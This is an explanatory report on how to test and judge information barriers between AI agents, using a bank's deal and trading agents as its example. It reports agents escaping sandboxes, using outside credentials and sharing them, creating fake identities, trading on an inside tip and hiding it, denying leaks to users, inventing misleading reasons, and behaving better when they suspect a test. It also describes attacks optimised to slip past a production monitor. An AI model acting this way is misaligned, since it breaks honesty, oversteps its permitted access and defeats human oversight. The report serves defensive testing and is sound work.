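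Three in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, a low rate for an event this serious. But the figure covers only break-ins at outside organisations, so it is weak evidence of how often agents crossed smaller boundaries. Anthropic also had the transcript of the April case for about three months before it began looking for such cases.

Also in July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic called the behaviour severe. A partner testing the next version, Mythos 5.1, saw it read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity. The second event may be more relevant to information barriers, because they are meant to stop a model from reading files on the other side.

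### Trading on a forbidden tip

Once a barrier has failed, the agent may still choose not to use what it has learned. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio under pressure to perform, then giving it an inside tip. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, recounts that GPT-4 traded on the tip and then avoided disclosing this to its fictional manager, although nobody had told it to lie. The likelihood of the trade changed substantially depending on whether GPT-4's instructions encouraged profit or strongly discouraged such trades.

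Shkolnikov argues that the experiment doesn't prove an intention to deceive. The researchers supplied the role, the pressure and the tip, and the model may simply have continued the story. The model's outputs also involved chance. Suppose a program flips one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it will trade on the tip and deny it without intending to deceive.

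A better test compares denying a trade that took place, which protects the profit, with admitting to a trade that never happened, which gains nothing. If a model favours only the profitable lie, the benefit of misleading somebody is probably influencing its answer. Shkolnikov ran stock-trading and guessing-game experiments on two newer families of open-weight models. Some behaviour that looked deceptive had a more innocent explanation, but other tests showed that what the recipient knew could affect whether the model preferred a deceptive answer.

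These experiments investigate why models give false reports, so they don't show how often the leading models of late 2026 would trade on a tip. A trade on inside information is a legal problem for the bank whatever the reason for it, even if the agent was playing a role. The trading agent's instructions should clearly forbid such trades and tell it to report any tip to compliance. Compliance staff should also compare the agent's orders with their private watch list, because its explanation may be false.

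### Signs of improvement

Newer models are better at respecting boundaries. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a low baseline, given its behavior in July, but a fall of more than 90% is still large.

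Anthropic measures this behaviour with a test called Siren, which O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. An agent gets a routine task in a sandbox with a known weakness, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. The test has 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). Some tasks stress urgency or ask the agent to search for something, but none tells it to leave the sandbox or permits it to use what is outside.

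Siren distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. The 3.1% and 39% figures appear to measure use. The rate of unauthorised use was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. However, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

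That last figure matters most for an information barrier. A programmer may be satisfied if an agent looks at a password but doesn't use it. But a trading agent that looks at the name of a takeover target now knows about the bid, and the bank can't easily show that the name didn't influence the agent's later trades. By this standard, the newest models improve on the old ones by much less than one would infer from the 3.1%.

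Anthropic reduced the rate at which its models reached outside their sandbox by 68% to 96% by telling them what kind of sandbox they were in, what they weren't allowed to reach, and that they should stop and report if they lacked permission. The rate for the newest models fell to about 2% or less. These instructions worked better than privacy instructions did in tests of oversharing, perhaps because "stay inside this folder" is easier to follow than "share only what is appropriate".

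Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, and used an automatic check that compares each action with what the user intended. With all three measures, unauthorised use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. The reporting tool gives an agent that finds a weakness a legitimate way to act on it, which OpenAI's agents seem to have lacked.

Siren's scenarios are deliberately tempting, so its rates will overstate how often agents try to get past information barriers in ordinary work. But the rates could understate it if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, and Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic warned in May that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A newer model may therefore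 try to get past a barrier less often but be more likely to succeed when it tries.

If an agent reaches outside the barrier in 2% of the cases where it is tempted to, there is about an 87% chance that this happens at least once in 100 independent cases. That is too high for a barrier that relies on the agent's restraint. The OpenAI incident was worse than this calculation assumes, because the attempts weren't independent. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board, where agents in later tests could use them. A bank that runs many copies of an agent should therefore revoke any exposed credential and pause the other copies as soon as one gets past the barrier.

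## Testing a barrier and deciding whether it is good enough

Leak rates vary so much with the model and the software connecting the agents that a bank can learn little about its barrier from other people's measurements. It has to test its own barrier, using the models, tools and accounts its agents will have in real work. It should start with the many routes between compartments that it can check without running an agent.

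### Trying every route

The list of routes should cover everything the two sides share. For the bank with a deal agent and a trading agent, that includes messages, folders, the search index, stored memory, logs, login accounts, the model service and its cache, the servers and the software package store. It also includes the data used to train each model, any model that grades both agents, and any orchestrator or manager that reads from one side and instructs the other.

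A tester can then log in with the trading agent's account and try each route directly, such as opening the deal folder, searching for the target's name, reading the deal agent's logs, or leaving a file in a shared store and collecting it from the other side. Many benchmarks count only the leaks that happen while agents work. Zhou and Zhang argue that a test should also count the unauthorised effects that remain possible, because an agent can finish a normal run without using its excess access. Testing only for misuse might have revealed nothing wrong with Virtu's open database.

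A direct attempt also gives stronger evidence than any number of clean runs, because a file system that refuses the trading agent's account will refuse it however the agent words its request. But the list will probably be incomplete, so the bank still has to watch agents at work. OpenAI's agents, for example, communicated through a package store that nobody had thought of as a way to send messages.

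### Planting canaries

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) places canaries in configuration files, where real passwords and keys would be. Each canary ends in six random characters, with about 2.2 billion possible combinations (36⁶), so any hit identifies the task it came from. Software searches nine output channels for the canary and records the session in which it first appeared. The bank could put a different canary in each folder, so that a hit would show which folder leaked.

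The paper's canaries all begin with the word "CANARY", and a current model could easily guess why. The paper's claim that an agent can't tell them from real credentials by their form is therefore doubtful. The bank's canaries should look like ordinary deal material, such as a code name or an offer price quoted to the penny.

*ContextLeak* (2025) uses random characters, rare words and false facts. Random characters are the easiest to search for, but an agent that summarises a memo will probably leave them out. A false fact, such as a factory in a town where the company has none, is more likely to survive a summary. The bank should plant false facts only in the files of an invented deal, because in real files they may mislead its own bankers.

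Finding a paraphrased fact takes more than a text search. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested their detectors on 1,000 passages, and exact matching alone found 8% of the leaks, while all the detectors together found 93%. One detector uses a language model to flag passages whose similarity in meaning to a protected fact is above a threshold. Lowering that threshold from 0.72 to 0.60 cut the share of missed leaks from 7.4% to 2.8%, but raised false alarms from 4.8% to 12.4%. The lower threshold is probably better for testing a barrier, because a person can review the flagged passages and dismiss false alarms but won't see the leaks that were missed.

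The bank should also test its own detector. It can send a few dozen paraphrases of the planted facts across the barrier on purpose and count how many the detector catches.

### Ordinary tasks, then hostile ones

Testing should start with ordinary tasks because careless agents leak information without any attacker, and because the results also show how much work the agents can do. OpenAI recommends that tests match the length and mix of real tasks. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in use. The bank could likewise turn every near miss into a test.

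The hostile tasks should cover each kind of agent the barrier has to stop. The tester can hide an instruction in a contract for the deal agent, ask the trading agent for a valuation it can't produce without the deal files, or tell both agents to work together to get the target's name across the barrier.

Such tests can do harm. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs live and reconsidered its test design. The bank should run its hostile tests on a copy of its systems, where a trading agent that acts on a planted tip can't place a real order.

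After every run, the tester should search the agents' messages, stored memory, tool calls and logs as well as their final outputs, because most of the leaks recorded in AgentLeak never reached an output. The tester can't do this for an outside law firm's agent, so the bank should treat anything it sends to that agent as released.

The bank should repeat the tests whenever it or a supplier changes a model, a tool, an agent's instructions or a permission. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool can start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. The direct attempts need few enough resources to run every night.

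### What a clean result proves

If a barrier leaks in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no leak in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Runs without a leak | 95% upper limit on the leak rate | Leaks a day at that rate, with 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
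| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A test of 300 runs with no leaks sounds thorough, but it is compatible with 100 leaks a day in a busy system.

The table assumes the detector catches every leak. If it doesn't, the tester must divide the limit by the share it catches. A detector that catches 93% of leaks raises the limit for 300 clean runs only slightly, to 1.07%. Exact matching, which caught 8% in El Yagoubi and colleagues' test, raises it to about 12%.

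The runs must also be independent. If the tester repeats 30 tasks ten times each and the agent behaves the same way every time, the 300 runs count as only 30, and the limit is 9.5%. Agents that interact aren't independent either. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had two agents compete for the same assignment in each run, and they caution against treating the two as separate samples.

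Small leak rates add up when a system has several routes. If five independent routes each leak in 1% of runs, the chance that a run leaks somewhere is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If the bank instead tests each of the five routes 300 times and finds no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 1% for each route and also about 1% for the total. The limits don't add up because five routes that each leaked at 1% would almost certainly have produced a leak somewhere in the 1,500 runs.

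### Attackers who adapt

These figures describe the tasks in the test, and an attacker can choose others. A leak rate of 1% may mean that every task leaks one time in 100, or that one task in 100 leaks every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds the leaking task can repeat it and succeed every time.

Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, tested a monitor that OpenAI had used in production, keeping the tasks the same and varying only the attacks. As they optimised the attacks with one method, reinforcement learning, the share that the monitor missed ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%. An attacker who tries ten times has about a 5% chance of getting at least one attempt through at the lowest miss rate, and about a 90% chance at the highest.

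A test of a barrier, like a test of a monitor, can give false confidence if the attacks are weak. The bank should let its testers study the barrier, see why each attempt failed and try again. It should also record how much effort they put in. "No leak after two skilled testers worked on it for a month" is more informative than "no leak in 300 scripted attacks", although a better-equipped attacker might still succeed.

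### Changing the secret

Searching for leaked text can't reveal a leak that changes only what an agent does. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measured such leaks in web-browsing agents. An agent read a private fact about its user, such as trade union membership, on one website. It then did a task on a second website, which offered an option matching each possible fact and a general option that worked equally well. The user had told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website.

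The agents chose the option that matched the secret in 61.1% of sessions, so the second website could read the secret from its own access log. In about a third of those sessions, the agent then assured the user that it had disclosed nothing.

To check that agents weren't picking the matching option for some other reason, the researchers varied the secret and shuffled the options. Agents chose an option in only 1.2% of sessions when it matched a different secret from the one they held. Agents with no secret chose the general option in 87.2% of sessions, compared with 31.2% for agents with one. These comparisons leave little doubt that the secret influenced the choice. The 61.1% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary browsing, though, because every test page offered an option that fitted the secret.

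Comparing different secrets in this way is a practical test of noninterference. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026), which applies the same standard to benchmark results, points out that showing a violation requires comparing two runs. One pair is enough if the system always responds the same way to the same input, but language models vary their answers, so the tester has to compare many runs.

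The bank could set up two copies of its system that differ only in the deal folder. In copy A, the folder describes a secret bid for Heron, an invented carmaker. In copy B, the bid is for an invented shipping company. The trading agent gets the same market data in both copies and has to buy shares in one of five carmakers, including Heron. The tester runs each copy 200 times, alternating between them so that any change in the model service affects both.

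| Possible result | Bought Heron in copy A | Bought Heron in copy B | Difference | 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 60 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 10 points | 2 to 18 points |
| No leak detected | 42 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 1 point | −7 to 9 points |

The first result is good evidence that information about the bid crossed the barrier, even if no message mentions the bid and the tester doesn't yet know how the information got through. The second result rules out an increase of more than about nine points but is quite compatible with an increase of five. Narrowing the range to one point either way would take about 12,300 runs of each copy.

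The tester also needs to know how the agent would react to a leak, and can find out by telling the agent about the bid in a third set of runs. If the agent then buys Heron 90% of the time instead of 20%, a leak would have a large effect. The nine-point limit then means that the secret influenced the agent in no more than about 13% of runs (9 divided by the 70-point difference). If the agent ignores the bid even when told about it, the test can't detect a leak. Lee and colleagues checked their method in the shekel market in a similar way.

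Even a precise null result covers only what the tester measured. The trading agent may have learned of the bid without buying Heron, or it may have changed the timing of its orders, which a test that recorded only their direction would miss. A leak may also occur only in rare conditions, such as a server overload. The tester should therefore record searches, refusals and response times as well as orders, and try several secrets.

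Some differences between the copies will be deliberate. If compliance staff ban trading in Heron because of the bid, the trading agent's orders will fail in copy A and succeed in copy B. The bank should decide before the test which differences it will accept, or it will be tempted to excuse whatever it finds.

### Models that suspect a test

An agent may behave better when it suspects a test, which would make the barrier look stronger than it is. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can also suspect a test without saying so, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the suspicions that models voice as a lower bound on how often they suspect one.

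Whether agents behave differently when they suspect a test seems to depend on the model and the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Taraz and colleagues found no sign that suspecting a test changed how often agents deceived others, though they couldn't exclude a modest effect.

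In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what most people worry about. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, and naming the wrong objective moved them the other way. Knowing what was being measured may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

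A bank therefore can't assume that its test results are too good or too bad by a known amount, but it can make the tests harder for the agent to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* starts from real conversations with identifying details removed. The bank could similarly reuse last quarter's tasks, replacing the real companies with invented ones, and avoid mentioning leaks in the instructions.

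An agent's awareness that it is being tested matters most when the barrier relies on the agent's restraint. To test the parts that don't, the bank can order the trading agent to find the target's name by any route in the copied system. An agent with that order has less reason to hold back if it suspects a test. If it refuses, a human tester or a more compliant model can use its account instead.

### What secrecy does to the work

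A test that counts only leaks would give a perfect score to agents that do nothing. Taraz and colleagues' experiment shows why a test should also record whether agents finish their work and tell the truth. In a simulated office, four employees leave their agents to divide up a project's tasks. Two have told colleagues in confidence that they won't work with Bob, who has harassed them, but one of the two has to. The agent that chairs the discussion keeps asking for concrete reasons.

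When the agents' instructions didn't mention confidentiality, 71% revealed the preference. A general instruction to keep private matters private lowered this to 29%. A strong, specific instruction lowered it to 1%, which is a very good result if disclosure is the only measure.

But most runs ended without a valid division of the work, because neither agent would give way. The researchers designed the conflict to be hard to resolve, so the secrecy instructions may not have caused these failures. Under the general instruction, 135 of the 140 agents running on open-weight models tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those gave their colleagues false or misleading reasons, although nobody had told them to deceive. A deal agent that has to keep a bid secret might likewise invent a reason for an unusual request, which would then appear in the bank's records.

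The bank should run the same tasks with the barrier on and off and compare how many the agents complete. Zhou and Zhang also recommend measuring false refusals, interruptions, and how much time and computing the checks use.

### Accepting or rejecting the barrier

The more harm one leak would do, the lower the leak rate has to be. Suppose a bid has to stay secret for 60 working days and the deal agent does 50 tasks a day, or 3,000 in all. If 0.1% of tasks leak, there is about a 95% chance of at least one leak before the announcement. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a leak rate of about one in 300,000 tasks, and demonstrating that rate would take roughly 900,000 test runs without a leak.

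For a secret like this, test runs can give the bank enough reason to reject a barrier, but not enough to accept one. To accept a barrier, the bank has to rely mainly on having closed routes in ways it can check directly, such as separate accounts, separate servers and a trading model that never trained on deal documents. If the barrier only protects an office seating plan, 300 clean test runs are enough to accept it.

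The bank then has to weigh the protection against the lost work. Checks that halve the number of completed tasks, as label checks did in several tests, may be worthwhile for a takeover but not for routine correspondence. The bank can recover the lost work without loosening the barrier for every task by giving the blocked tasks to people on the deal team.

A barrier can also hide evidence from the people supervising the agents. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring depends on examining a system's actions, outputs and other evidence. If every reviewer sees only one compartment, the deal agent's message may look harmless and the trading agent's order may look ordinary, as the separate warnings did at Wells Fargo Advisors. The bank can test for this by staging such a leak and checking whether anyone connects the message to the order. If nobody does, the bank needs a reviewer who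 can read both sides and halt an agent, but can't send text to either agent.

Finally, the bank should consider which safeguards would still work if the barrier failed. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of leaks together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they miss the same leaks. Safeguards based on language models probably share many weaknesses. Griffin and colleagues developed all their attacks against substitute monitors, and the attacks still worked on the real one.

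A second model that reads the deal agent's messages is therefore a poor backup for a barrier that already relies on a model's judgement. A better backup is to compare the trading agent's orders with the compliance department's private watch list, because a hidden instruction in a contract can't influence that check and it may catch a leak that left no text. The bank should run its hostile tests with the barrier and the backup both switched on and count how often both fail in the same run.
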